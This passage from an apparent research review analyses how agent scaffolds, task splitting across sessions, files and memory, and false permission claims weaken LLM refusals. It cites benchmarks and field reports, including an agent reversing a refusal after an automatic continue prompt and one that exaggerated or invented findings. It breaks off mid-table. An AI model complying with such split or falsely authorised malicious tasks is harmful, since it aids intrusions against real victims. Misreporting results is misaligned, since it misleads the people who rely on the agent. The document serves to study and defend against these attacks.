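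Existing code also seems to make models less likely to refuse. GPT-4.1 complied with 33% of tasks in an empty workspace, 98% with one file present and 97% with several. Saha and colleagues argue that the surrounding code makes a malicious request look like routine code completion. Avoiding explicit malware terms has a similar effect. In the empty workspace, GPT-4.1 produced harmful code for 15% of requests that used such terms and 49% of those that only described the program's function.

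These rates are harder to compare across workspaces than they look in the table. In the workspaces with existing code, the judge counted any completion as harmful, even if the added part was harmless alone, because it became part of a malicious program. The judge also counted an unfinished placeholder as a refusal, so an agent that tried to comply but failed to finish the code could look safe.

The attacker in the multi-file workspace started with a nearly complete malicious project, which the researchers had generated with an uncensored model, so a high rate there doesn't mean that the agent supplied most of the harm. Someone with access to such a model could also ask it for the missing function. The empty workspace is a better test of what an agent could do for a novice, and there 28% of tasks led to harmful code that ran. Code that runs without an error may still not work as intended against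 a real target.

### When the scaffold replies to a refusal

In a chat window, a refusal normally returns control to the user, but an agent running without supervision has no user present to take over. When the model in OpenHands replied with text instead of an action, the program automatically sent it instructions to continue with whatever approach it thought suitable, to finish if it had solved the task, and never to ask for human help.

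Saha and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4.1 first declined to write attack code but reversed its refusal after this automatic message. It reasoned that creating real attack code would be unethical and that it should provide educational material instead. It then created a file that it described as an educational simulation. The researchers report that later steps in such runs expanded partial code into full implementations.

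This is a multi-turn exchange in which ordinary software takes the place of a persistent user. The message prompts the model to try again and presents "finish" as the option for a solved task, without mentioning refusal. It contains no deception, and nobody wrote it as a jailbreak. To decline, the model has to end the run with the right command, because the loop continues if it only writes that it won't help.

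The example shows that a refusal can be reversed in this way, but not how often this happens or how much of the difference between chatbots and agents it explains. Earlier experiments on chat models found that a refusal in the history makes another refusal more likely, so some models may keep refusing. Reversed refusals explain none of the headline gap in the web-agent study, because the agent never refused and later acted in any run on the imitation websites. It did so in 7 of 30 runs on real websites. Researchers could measure the effect of the message itself by running the same tasks twice and ending one set of runs at the first refusal.

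### How large the increase is

In JAWS-Bench, putting a model inside an agent increases attack success by a factor of 1.6. This summary figure covers only the explicit requests in the empty workspace, but *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) repeats it as a general result about coding agents.

| Model | Without agent (%) | With agent (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1 | 15.0 | 0.44 |
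| o1 | 10.0 | 18.8 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4 | 63.8 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.3 | 26.3 | 2.33 |
| Mistral Large | 32.4 | 57.5 | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.8 | 60.0 | 1.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0 | 72.5 | 2.07 |

The figure of 1.6 is the average of the seven ratios, which gives a lot of weight to models that started with a low rate. For example, Qwen3 gained 15 points and has a ratio of 2.33, while DeepSeek-R1 gained 20 points and has a ratio of only 1.47. The mean success rate rose from 31.4% to 44.8%, a factor of about 1.4. Both figures are correct, but 1.4 is closer to what most readers would understand by an average increase in attack success.

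GPT-4.1 instead fell from 34% to 15%, but this doesn't mean the scaffold made it safer. In the logs, the agent still complied in about 35% of cases, though it often asked the user for clarification. Nobody was there to answer, so it left the workspace unchanged. A person supervising the agent could have answered and received the code.

The choice of scaffold can also affect how often a model complies. On the same explicit requests, GPT-4.1 produced harmful code 28.8% of the time in another framework, SWE-Agent, almost twice its rate in OpenHands. Across explicit and indirect requests combined, the rates in the two frameworks were nearly equal, at 31.3% and 32.0%. Instructions within a scaffold can change the result too. Saha and colleagues found that adding a safety instruction reduced compliance in four of five models.

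### Sixty thousand evaluations with little change

A much larger experiment seems to contradict these findings. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered the hypotheses in advance and compared six models from early 2026 with and without three common scaffolds. The analysis covers 60,112 scored answers.

One scaffold used ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning, actions and observations. In the second, a multi-agent scaffold, another copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it once. The third, map-reduce, split each question into smaller ones, sent them to separate model calls and combined the results.

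The models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when called directly. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the two-point margin the study had set in advance for practical equivalence. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The table breaks down the changes by model.

| Model | Direct (%) | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
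| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The differences are even wider within a single benchmark. On questions that test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, changes that an average over models would hide.

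Much of the drop in scores under map-reduce may come from how it handles multiple-choice questions. The model calls that worked on the smaller questions almost never received the answer options, so the final call had to match their combined work to one of the options. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. Gringras also found that switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, and changing the scoring method to suit, moved scores on several benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold. A lower score under map-reduce is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more willing to do harm.

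The study is compatible with the findings about browser and coding agents because its benchmarks mostly test social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmless requests. Only 125 of the 2,617 test items were unsafe prompts that a model should refuse, and those called for an answer rather than an action. If the refusal rate on those 125 had fallen by 50 percentage points, the pooled score would have dropped by only about 2.4 points.

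The scaffolds were also limited compared with a browser or coding agent. ReAct had a calculator, a text search limited to the prompt, and a scratchpad, and the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the recorded runs. In most of the others, it answered almost as a chatbot would. The experiment is good evidence against the broad claim that any scaffold makes a model less safe, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent with email access will carry out a fraud.

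### Malicious tasks with several tools

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tests agents on 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and expands them to 440 by varying the detail and hints. Each task requires two to eight tools. The tools are simulated, so an agent can appear to send a message or search a marketplace without affecting anyone.

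The benchmark's main measure is a harm score from 0 to 100%, based on a checklist for each task. An agent earns partial credit for completing some steps, such as contacting the right person with a suitable message. Measuring task completion matters because a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing but leave it too confused to do the work. A separate judge checks for refusals. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, the whole task counts as refused if the agent refuses at any point in the run. Some tasks marked as refused may therefore include harmful steps the agent had already taken.

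Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%. GPT-4o refused 48.9% and scored 48.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. A fixed jailbreak template, adapted from one for chatbots, removed most of Claude's refusals and raised its harm score to 68.7%. The jailbreak did not make the agent less competent: on the tasks it no longer refused, Claude scored 81.9%, almost exactly its score on harmless versions.

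For part of the benchmark, the team also wrote similar requests that a chatbot could answer in one reply. The table compares refusal rates in per cent.

| Model | Agent, direct request | Chat, direct request | Agent, jailbreak | Chat, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 72.7 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4 | 93.2 | 68.2 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6 | 95.5 | 29.5 | 72.7 |

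All four models refused direct requests less often as agents, but the differences for the Claude models were only about seven points. The jailbreak made the gap much wider for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which a test with direct requests alone would have missed. Claude 3 Haiku, however, refused the jailbreak more often as an agent. The chat requests were similar but not identical to the agent requests, so some of these differences may come from the wording.

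Small changes to the scaffold moved refusal rates in both directions. Many providers let developers force a model to call a tool, which prevents it from starting with a refusal. With this setting, Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate fell from 83.7% to 63.3% and its harm score rose from 11.1% to 33.9%. Asking models to reason about their plan before acting raised refusal rates from 48.9% to 61.7% for GPT-4o and from 85.2% to 93.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is hard to attribute the weaker refusals to agents in general, since one added instruction partly reversed the drop.

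AgentHarm does not include multi-turn jailbreaks. The user sends one message, and the agent works until it stops. The benchmark measures how a model behaves over many steps after a single request, but not whether a user who adapts to the agent's replies would succeed more often.

### Results on newer models

Refusals can weaken before an agent has taken any action. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) kept the model and the harmful requests the same and changed only the surrounding text. As a chatbot with its default system prompt, the model refused 58% of the time. When the input also included an agent's role, instructions for using tools and the tools' specifications, the refusal rate fell to 3%. In BrowserART, adding tools to a chat made little difference, so the effect probably depends on the model and on how the developer presents the tools.

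*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its safety when choosing tool calls. Models chose unsafe tool calls for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusing was weaker during tool selection, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call.

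Restoring the signal tests whether this weakness causes the unsafe calls. In four of the five models, restoring it stopped only a minority of the unsafe calls, and in most of those cases the model made no call instead of a safer one. The lost signal therefore explains part of the failure, and something else in the tool setting must explain the rest.

Comparisons like these depend on what counts as a refusal. A chatbot asked to transfer money may reply that it has no access to a bank account. No transfer happens, but the model hasn't objected to one and might go ahead if it had access. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model says that the request is harmful or not allowed. A study that counted every "I can't" as a refusal would overstate both the chatbot's safety and the difference between chat and agent.

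An agent setting can also make an attack less effective. In *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026), delivering a jailbreak through a simulated tool result lowered its success rate on GPT-4o from 58% to 20%. The model may have given less weight to text from a tool than to the same text from a user.

Other studies tested agents without a matching chat condition, so they show how often current agents comply but not whether the scaffold is responsible. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested nine agents that operate a phone, including ones based on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the agents rarely refused to misuse the phone, and they succeeded more often at tasks that look ordinary, such as online fraud.

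*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that agent frameworks generally attempted about 95% of tasks or more, whatever the safety training of the underlying model. But a task counted as attempted if the agent went ahead in any one of three runs, so an independent 63% chance of going ahead in each run would be enough to reach 95%. The paper also focuses on harmless-looking instructions that lead to harm, which are harder to recognise as dangerous than an open request for a crime.

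Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate depends heavily on the test. In *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026), it refused 84.1% of 208 AgentHarm scenarios. In *ANCHOR* (2026), where an automated auditor tried to get harmful work out of command-line agents, the same model running in Claude Code refused none of the tasks in two sets of 30 runs. The AgentHarm tasks state their malicious purpose openly, and many developers have had access to them since 2024, while the auditor could present its requests as realistic work. The difference therefore probably comes more from the requests than from the scaffold.

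*ANCHOR* also varied the scaffold. Several models refused nothing in either Claude Code or OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, but their scores for catastrophic risk were higher in OpenClaw. GLM-4.5 scored 60.7 in Claude Code and 71.0 in OpenClaw, and Qwen3 235B scored 57.7 and 70.7. The scaffold can therefore affect how much damage a model does even when the model refuses nothing.

The most recent evidence, from *SEAM* (2026), is more encouraging. *SEAM* tested computer-use agents on tasks where the harm becomes clear only when the agent combines information from different screens. On the paper's main set of risky tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 took a harmful action in 0.0% of runs. It left only 0.4% of runs unfinished, so failure to complete the tasks does not explain its low rate. GPT-6.1 Sol took a harmful action in 3.6% of runs at low reasoning effort and 0.2% at high effort, but 94.7%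 of the high-effort runs reached the step limit, often because the agent kept returning to the same pages.

Ten configurations of models from other developers did much worse on medical tasks, taking harmful actions between 20% and 95% of the time. No malicious user was trying to persuade any of these agents, so even the best results provide little evidence about resistance to jailbreaks. They do show that some current models can recognise harm while working through a scaffold.

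## Tasks split across sessions, files and memory

An agent can save its work, stop, and continue the task in a later session with an empty history. A chatbot user can also clear the history by opening a new chat. An attacker can use these breaks to split a forbidden task so that no single conversation contains its goal.

### Four parts and one goal

Suppose a forbidden result requires answering a textbook question, writing a short program, drafting a document, and combining the three. Many people need one of the first three parts for ordinary reasons. If an attacker requests each of them in a separate session, each session contains only one part, and the model has little reason to refuse.

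The harm then comes from combining the parts. *SoK* attributes it to the orchestration, meaning whatever divides the task and joins the results. Part D may not involve the model at all. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a service's own records can look the same whether or not someone combines the answers elsewhere.

Splitting a task adds points of failure, because every part has to succeed. If each of the four parts independently has a 90% chance of success, the whole task has a 66% chance (0.9⁴). But the attacker can retry a failed part without repeating the rest. Allowing one retry per part raises each part's chance of success to 99% and the whole task's to 96%, even if the model would almost always refuse a direct request for X. The attacker also has to know how to divide the task and recognise a good piece, which takes some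 of the skill that the model was supposed to supply.

Since the model retains nothing between sessions, something else has to carry the partial results:

| Carrier | Where the partial results are | What joins them |
|---|---|---|
| Person or program | The attacker's own notes or software | The attacker, out of the service's sight |
| Files and other artefacts | Documents, code or database records that the agent leaves behind | A later session that opens them |
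| Persistent memory | Notes that the scaffold keeps about a user or project | A later session that receives them, often without anyone asking |

### Recombining the answers outside the service

There is little research on splitting tasks across sessions. *SoK* covers 45 multi-turn attack methods but discusses only three that do this. Two recombine the answers outside any session, and the third recombines them through artefacts. Some code for such attacks is public, but *SoK* found none that allowed components to be removed one at a time, so it analyses session splitting without running experiments.

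The best measurements come from Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, who gave the attacker two models. The weak one, Qwen2.5 7B, refuses nothing but knows too little to do the task. The strong one knows enough but refuses. The weak model divides a harmful question into smaller ones, sends each to the strong model separately, and assembles a final answer from the replies. The researchers define the attacker's gain, which they call uplift, as

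Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. If a small uncensored model can already do a task, an attacker gains little by attacking the strong one.

To leave room for uplift, the team generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 on biology. Strong models that didn't refuse these questions agreed on the answers, safety-trained models refused them, and weak models mostly got them wrong. Each attack could call the strong model up to 12 times per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

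| Strong model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Best of three single-turn jailbreaks | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 13.0 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 65.3 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 20.7 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Splitting the task worked far better than any jailbreak against GPT-5, the newest of these models, but an ordinary jailbreak worked as well or better against Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Claude models. An attacker probably gains most from splitting when the target model resists other attacks.

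The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what GPT-5 contributed. The questions were multiple-choice. Refusals score zero, but the weak model always answers and gets some questions right by chance. The fairer baseline is the weak model alone, which Brown and colleagues put near random guessing. The splitting column also uses a weak model that the team fine-tuned to write better sub-questions. Without the fine-tuning, the figure for GPT-5 was 45.3%. With only 50 questions, a different set could easily move any of these results by ten percentage points.

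Nor did every part look harmless. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions, so the attacker often had to work from an incomplete set.

### Files that outlast the session

An agent can also combine the parts of a split task itself if it can open in a later session what it saved in an earlier one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested this with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks such as data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The agents ran in OpenHands with working copies of services a company might use, including a database, a code host and a file store. GPT-4o split each task into six parts on average. The researchers cleared the conversation history between parts, so the agent could learn about earlier sessions only from the changes it had made to files and services.

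The table gives percentages of tasks. A split task counts as refused if the agent refused any part of it, and success means the agent met every condition of the harmful goal.

| Agents | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Succeeded, whole | Succeeded, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 88.3–96.4 | 5.5–16.6 | 2.8 at most | 42.7–68.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

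If a task has six parts and the agent decides whether to refuse each one independently, the six agents' refusal rates for split tasks imply that they refuse each part only 1% to 3% of the time. Three safety classifiers, shown the parts one by one, labelled about 97% of them harmless.

Splitting a task increases success partly by reducing refusals and partly because short, specific requests are easier to carry out. The second effect is clearest in Qwen3-Coder, which refused few tasks to begin with. Of the tasks it did not refuse, it completed about 21% when they came whole and 33% when they came in parts. After splitting, refusals accounted for at most a third of failures for most agents, and the rest came from agents that tried and made mistakes. An uncensored Llama 3.1 8B refused nothing but completed no tasks, which suggests why an attacker would bother splitting tasks instead of using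 a small model with no safeguards.

Kothamasu and colleagues built the tasks to be divisible, so their results cover only tasks that divide cleanly and don't measure how many forbidden tasks do. They also ran the larger models through the benchmark only once. They cleared the history to imitate an attacker with several accounts, but all the sessions worked on the same files and services. An attacker using separate accounts would need access to one shared workspace from all of them, and the company that runs the workspace would have the whole job stored on its disks.

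Saved files can also carry an attack without the user's knowledge. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to teach an agent a task. In its main example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer records, and a tampered skill makes the agent add a note to the summary requesting an extra upload. The user then asks the agent to submit the summary in a new session, which has no record of where the note came from. A second tampered skill tells the agent to carry out pending notes, and the agent sends a copy of the records to the attacker.

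Across 270 such cases and seven models in Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, the attacks succeeded between 46.7% and 77.4% of the time. In 53% of runs, the agent also finished the user's real task, so the user might notice nothing. This is closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak because the skills come from an attacker, not the user.

Liao and colleagues also counted how often the attack worked through the saved file as planned, and found lower rates of 35.6% to 61.1%. The remaining successes reached the same harmful result by another route. Because the attacker controlled a skill in both sessions, the experiment can't show whether a poisoned file would have worked without instructions in the second session to act on it.

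### Memory that a later session reads

An agent usually opens a file because the task calls for it, but many scaffolds add notes from memory to the model's input at the start of a session or whenever they seem relevant. Text that an attacker gets into memory can therefore influence unrelated conversations.

There is much less evidence for jailbreaks through memory than through files. Mia and colleagues, whose survey includes 116 jailbreak attacks, describe one that targets memory, called MINJA. The attacker sends only ordinary queries, worded so that the agent stores misleading content, which takes effect only if the agent retrieves it in a later interaction. Mia and colleagues say the evidence for jailbreaks through memory "remains limited".

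An assistant's memory can carry a false claim of permission between sessions, as well as part of a task. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study of AI logs from attackers' machines, describes a Russian-speaking fraudster who stored a note in an assistant's memory. In it, the fraudster claimed to be a professional security tester, described all targets as "pre-approved" and told the model to work without ethical refusals. Every later session began with the note in place, so the fraudster did not have to argue the point again.

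Nobody has measured how much this note helped. Researchers could test it by sending the same requests with the permission in memory, in the user's message, or left out, and comparing how often the model refuses. Another of the study's cases suggests that the effect has limits. A Spanish-speaking attacker wrote a permanent identity as a criminal hacker into an agent's configuration files, but the model still resisted when asked to look for weaknesses in an app. The attacker eventually switched to an uncensored model.

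### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied prompt logs that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on the computers where they run. The attackers had accidentally exposed these logs online, one of the group's technical leaders told Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

The attackers' most common method was to claim, often in a few words and without proof, that they owned the system they were attacking. Others described the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. The researchers found no elaborate encoding or sophisticated jailbreaks. Some attackers split risky work across several sessions and files. According to Axios, some also opened a new session partway through a task to get past restrictions, which works like a restart in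 the attack loop.

The clearest case of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit analysed by Oasis Security, according to *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026). Its operators defined more than a dozen agents with separate roles and wrote 15 procedures, each for one stage of an intrusion. No agent had the full objective, and the instructions used neutral verbs. The operators used the toolkit to break into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected.

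In other cases the models objected. One refused to run an exploit against a live website and asked for written authorisation, though in other sessions the same user got help with password attacks after saying "it's my own site". Another model resisted helping a man build a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had supplied the basic version. In a bulk-mail operation, a model called the plan "phishing-adjacent", then dropped its objection when the user falsely claimed that the recipients were former customers. None of these cases required splitting the task, and the last is a short, ordinary multi-turn jailbreak.

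Cisco Talos calls its collection "a significant corpus" but doesn't give its size, explain how it chose the cases, or count how often each method appeared or failed. The records vary widely between cases. One operation left 64 sessions, another five, and a third two, though those two contained more than 4,200 tool actions. For a campaign that stole credentials from web servers, the researchers recovered instruction files and output but no conversation. In a cryptocurrency-mining case, the conversations did not connect the AI to the mining tools. The researchers also say they often couldn't tell a criminal from a legitimate tester, since both make the same claims about permission.

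Intent is especially hard to infer when work is divided. Honest programmers also spread projects over many sessions and files, because large programs are easier to manage in pieces and long sessions run out of context. The Hephaestus design looks deliberate from its wording. In other cases, a log of small tasks might record an attempt at evasion or normal software development for a bad purpose. Without a matching run in which the attacker asked for everything at once, the logs also can't show that the model complied because the work was split.

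### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known field case, an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

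The attackers' framework divided each intrusion into technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The software around the agents tracked the state of the attack and combined results from many sessions, which is the first carrier. Claude also kept structured notes of what it had found, the second carrier, so the work could resume after interruptions and pass from one operator to another.

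The operators also lied to Claude, saying that they worked for security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting started. Its account doesn't show how much each method contributed, and splitting the tasks might have achieved much less without the false story.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose targets and approved the main steps. Security researchers questioned this figure when the report appeared. They also complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' addresses or file signatures, that would let others check the account or search their own networks.

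Both criticisms seem fair. Anthropic inferred the share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, without explaining what counts as a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw while a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude does nearly all the work if it is measured by time, but the person makes the most important decision. Anthropic also reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so people had to check the results. These problems cast little doubt on the claim about session splitting, that the attackers divided the job among agents that each saw only a part.

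### Reports from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign's methods in every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, and notes that public software now provides much of the same scaffolding. The report includes technical indicators for some cases.

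In one case, a Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products could detect its malware. When a product detected it, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until it passed. The human operators intervened mainly to edit the skill files that directed the agents, so the plan was stored in those files and not in any conversation. In another case, an extortion group stole a company's API key, a credential that lets software call the model at its owner's expense, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the provider, those sessions would have appeared to come from the victim.

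*AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Sophos, describes a similar arrangement used by an attacker whom the company discovered inside a customer's network in May. The attacker used a commercial coding assistant to coordinate about a dozen agents, which wrote and tested malware on separate virtual machines. The agents saved every result in version control, a system that stores successive versions of files, and improved it on the next pass. The attacker later used the output to deploy ransomware. Files clearly carried the work from one agent to the next, but that alone doesn't show that the attacker divided it to avoid refusals, because running agents in parallel is also faster.

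### The attackers nobody caught

All these accounts describe people who made a mistake or set off an alarm. If careful splitting helps attackers avoid notice, it will be rarer in the records than in reality. Let s be the share of attackers who split their tasks carefully, d_s the chance of catching one of them, and d_o the chance of catching anyone else. The share of careful splitters among those caught is

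s·d_s / (s·d_s + (1 − s)·d_o)

Suppose that half of all attackers split their tasks carefully, and that investigators catch 2% of them and 20% of the rest. Careful splitters would make up only about 9% of known cases. Nobody can replace these invented numbers with real ones using the logs alone, because the logs contain no information about the attackers who weren't caught.

The size of this bias depends on how investigators find their cases. Another Anthropic study examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators identified them. Attackers whose sessions all look innocent are the least likely to appear in such a sample. The 2026 misuse report is even more selective, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for it and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

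Cisco Talos found its attackers through files they had left exposed, regardless of what their requests looked like, so its collection should be less biased against attackers who split their tasks. But careless people are probably overrepresented in it, and they may also be the most likely to try a one-line claim of permission and stop there if it works. The finding that attackers needed no elaborate tricks is good evidence about the people in the logs, but more careful attackers may use better methods, or may also have found that they don't need them.

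A provider also has records only of its own service. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude. If an attacker sent parts A and B to Claude, sent part C to another company's model and did part D on a laptop, each company would see only a few ordinary requests and would have no case to report.

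## Telling a new kind of exploit from an amplified old one

It is hard to tell a new exploit from an amplified old one by how the attack looks, because a better search can raise a success rate as much as a new flaw can. For example, splitting an attack across sessions looks new, and an agent that keeps rewording the same request looks like an old attack that now takes less effort, but neither impression is reliable. Software security has had to separate new exploits from amplified old ones for decades, and its vocabulary is a good place to start.

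### Weakness, vulnerability and tool

Security engineers rely on two public catalogues run by MITRE, a US non-profit. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as an instruction. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists particular flaws in particular products. CVE-2023-34362 is a SQL injection flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, which criminals used in 2023 to steal data from many organisations. A tool such as sqlmap, which searches websites for SQL injection flaws and exploits those it finds, makes an old weakness much easier to exploit but is not itself a weakness or a vulnerability.

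The distinction between new and amplified old exploits applies well to the software around a model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes AgentFuzz, an automated testing tool that found 34 previously unknown flaws in 20 open-source agents, 23 of which received CVE numbers. The flaws included SQL injection and command injection, which are old types of weakness appearing in new products.

Jailbreaks fit poorly into software vulnerability categories such as those in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A developer can repair a SQL injection flaw by sending the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the text can't run as an instruction. A model has no equivalent line of code to change. Its tendency to refuse depends on billions of numerical weights, and an attack's chance of success varies with the wording and the conversation history. If retraining cuts that chance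 from 60% to 5%, the vulnerability is only partly fixed, and it may return in the next version of the model. CWE has an entry for prompts that fail to keep users' input apart from developers' instructions (CWE-1427), but it is far too broad to distinguish escalation from decomposition.

One rule from the CVE programme that carries over to models is to give separate numbers to flaws that a developer can fix independently. Two attacks on a model therefore belong to the same exploit class if the same kind of repair would lower both success rates by a similar proportion. Amplification makes an existing exploit cheaper, faster, more persistent or more damaging without adding a flaw.

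### Five tests

| Test | Question | Answer that favours a new class |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budget | Does the attack beat the old one with the same budget and judge? | Yes, by more than chance |
| Replay | Do its last messages still work when a tester resends them without the scaffold? | No, although the full sequence does |
| Repair | Would repairing the known flaw stop it? | No |
| Scope | Does detecting it require a wider observation scope? | Yes, but only as weak evidence |
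| Outcome | Does it produce a new kind of result, such as an executed action? | Yes, but only as weak evidence |

The equal-budget and replay tests adapt published experiments. The scope test comes from *SoK*, and the outcome test draws on two surveys of agent security. The repair test is an inference from how software engineers count flaws. That test and the method of combining all five into a verdict are proposals, not established standards.

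If a new attack loses its advantage over an older one when both get the same number of calls, the advantage came from extra attempts. When each attack is tested on 100 requests and succeeds about half the time, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a more skilful attacker can also win with an equal budget. *SoK* built three versions of the X-Teaming attack with the same number of turns and retries. The first followed a fixed strategy, the second adjusted its strategy to feedback, and the third used agents to plan. Success rose from 54% to 64% to 82% on GPT-4o, and from 27% to 34% to 47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash. The paper treats these as distinct levels of capability, which seems right, but the capability is the attacker's, and nothing in the result suggests that the target needs a different fix at each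 level.

A tester can send the last messages of a successful attack by hand in a new session. If they work, the scaffold and the earlier turns helped to find the exploit but aren't part of it. If they repeatedly fail while the full sequence works, the attack depends on something the earlier turns set up. The tester has to replay the full sequence too, because any single replay can fail by chance.

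**Repair.** Suppose a repair lowers the old attack's success rate from a₀ to a₁ and the new attack's rate from b₀ to b₁. The shares of success it removes are

1 − a₁/a₀ and 1 − b₁/b₀

Suppose a repair for the old attack cuts its success rate from 60% to 6%. If the new attack's rate falls from 50% to 5%, it has also dropped by 90%, and the two attacks probably rely on the same flaw. If the new attack's rate falls only to 45%, a 10% drop, it probably relies on something else. This test works only if the repair also stops reworded versions of the old attack, because if it only blocks a single phrase, every synonym would look like a new class of exploit.

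**Scope.** Whether a defender needs to see more to catch an attack depends partly on what the defender already looks at. If the online shop's filter reads one message at a time, it will miss the customer's four-turn trick for getting the discount code. A filter that reads whole conversations may catch the trick, but the model has the same flaw either way. The need for wider scope therefore means that existing safeguards will miss more attacks, which is worrying, but it is weak evidence that the model has a new flaw.

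*SoK* also assigns its scopes by reading how each method works, not by running detectors. It lists Crescendo twice, as a form of escalation with session-level scope and as a form of strategy refinement with turn-level scope.

An attack's outcome depends on what the model can access. The same persuasion that gets a discount code from a chatbot might get a refund from an agent with a refund tool. The damage is greater, but removing the tool would reduce it without making the model harder to persuade. Software security records the type of mistake in CWE and the severity in a separate score. Mia and colleagues similarly separate the route by which hostile text reaches an agent from the attacker's objective.

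Testers still have to look for new outcomes, because a safe final reply can hide them.

### Verdicts on six cases

In this table, "for" means the evidence favours a new class and "against" means it favours amplification. Persistent memory has two rows because a user's own notes and a memory shared between users raise different problems.

| Case | Equal budget | Replay | Repair | Wider scope | New outcome | Verdict |
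|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | For, but untested against fresh chats | Mixed | For, but the repair was narrow | Yes | No | New class not yet shown |
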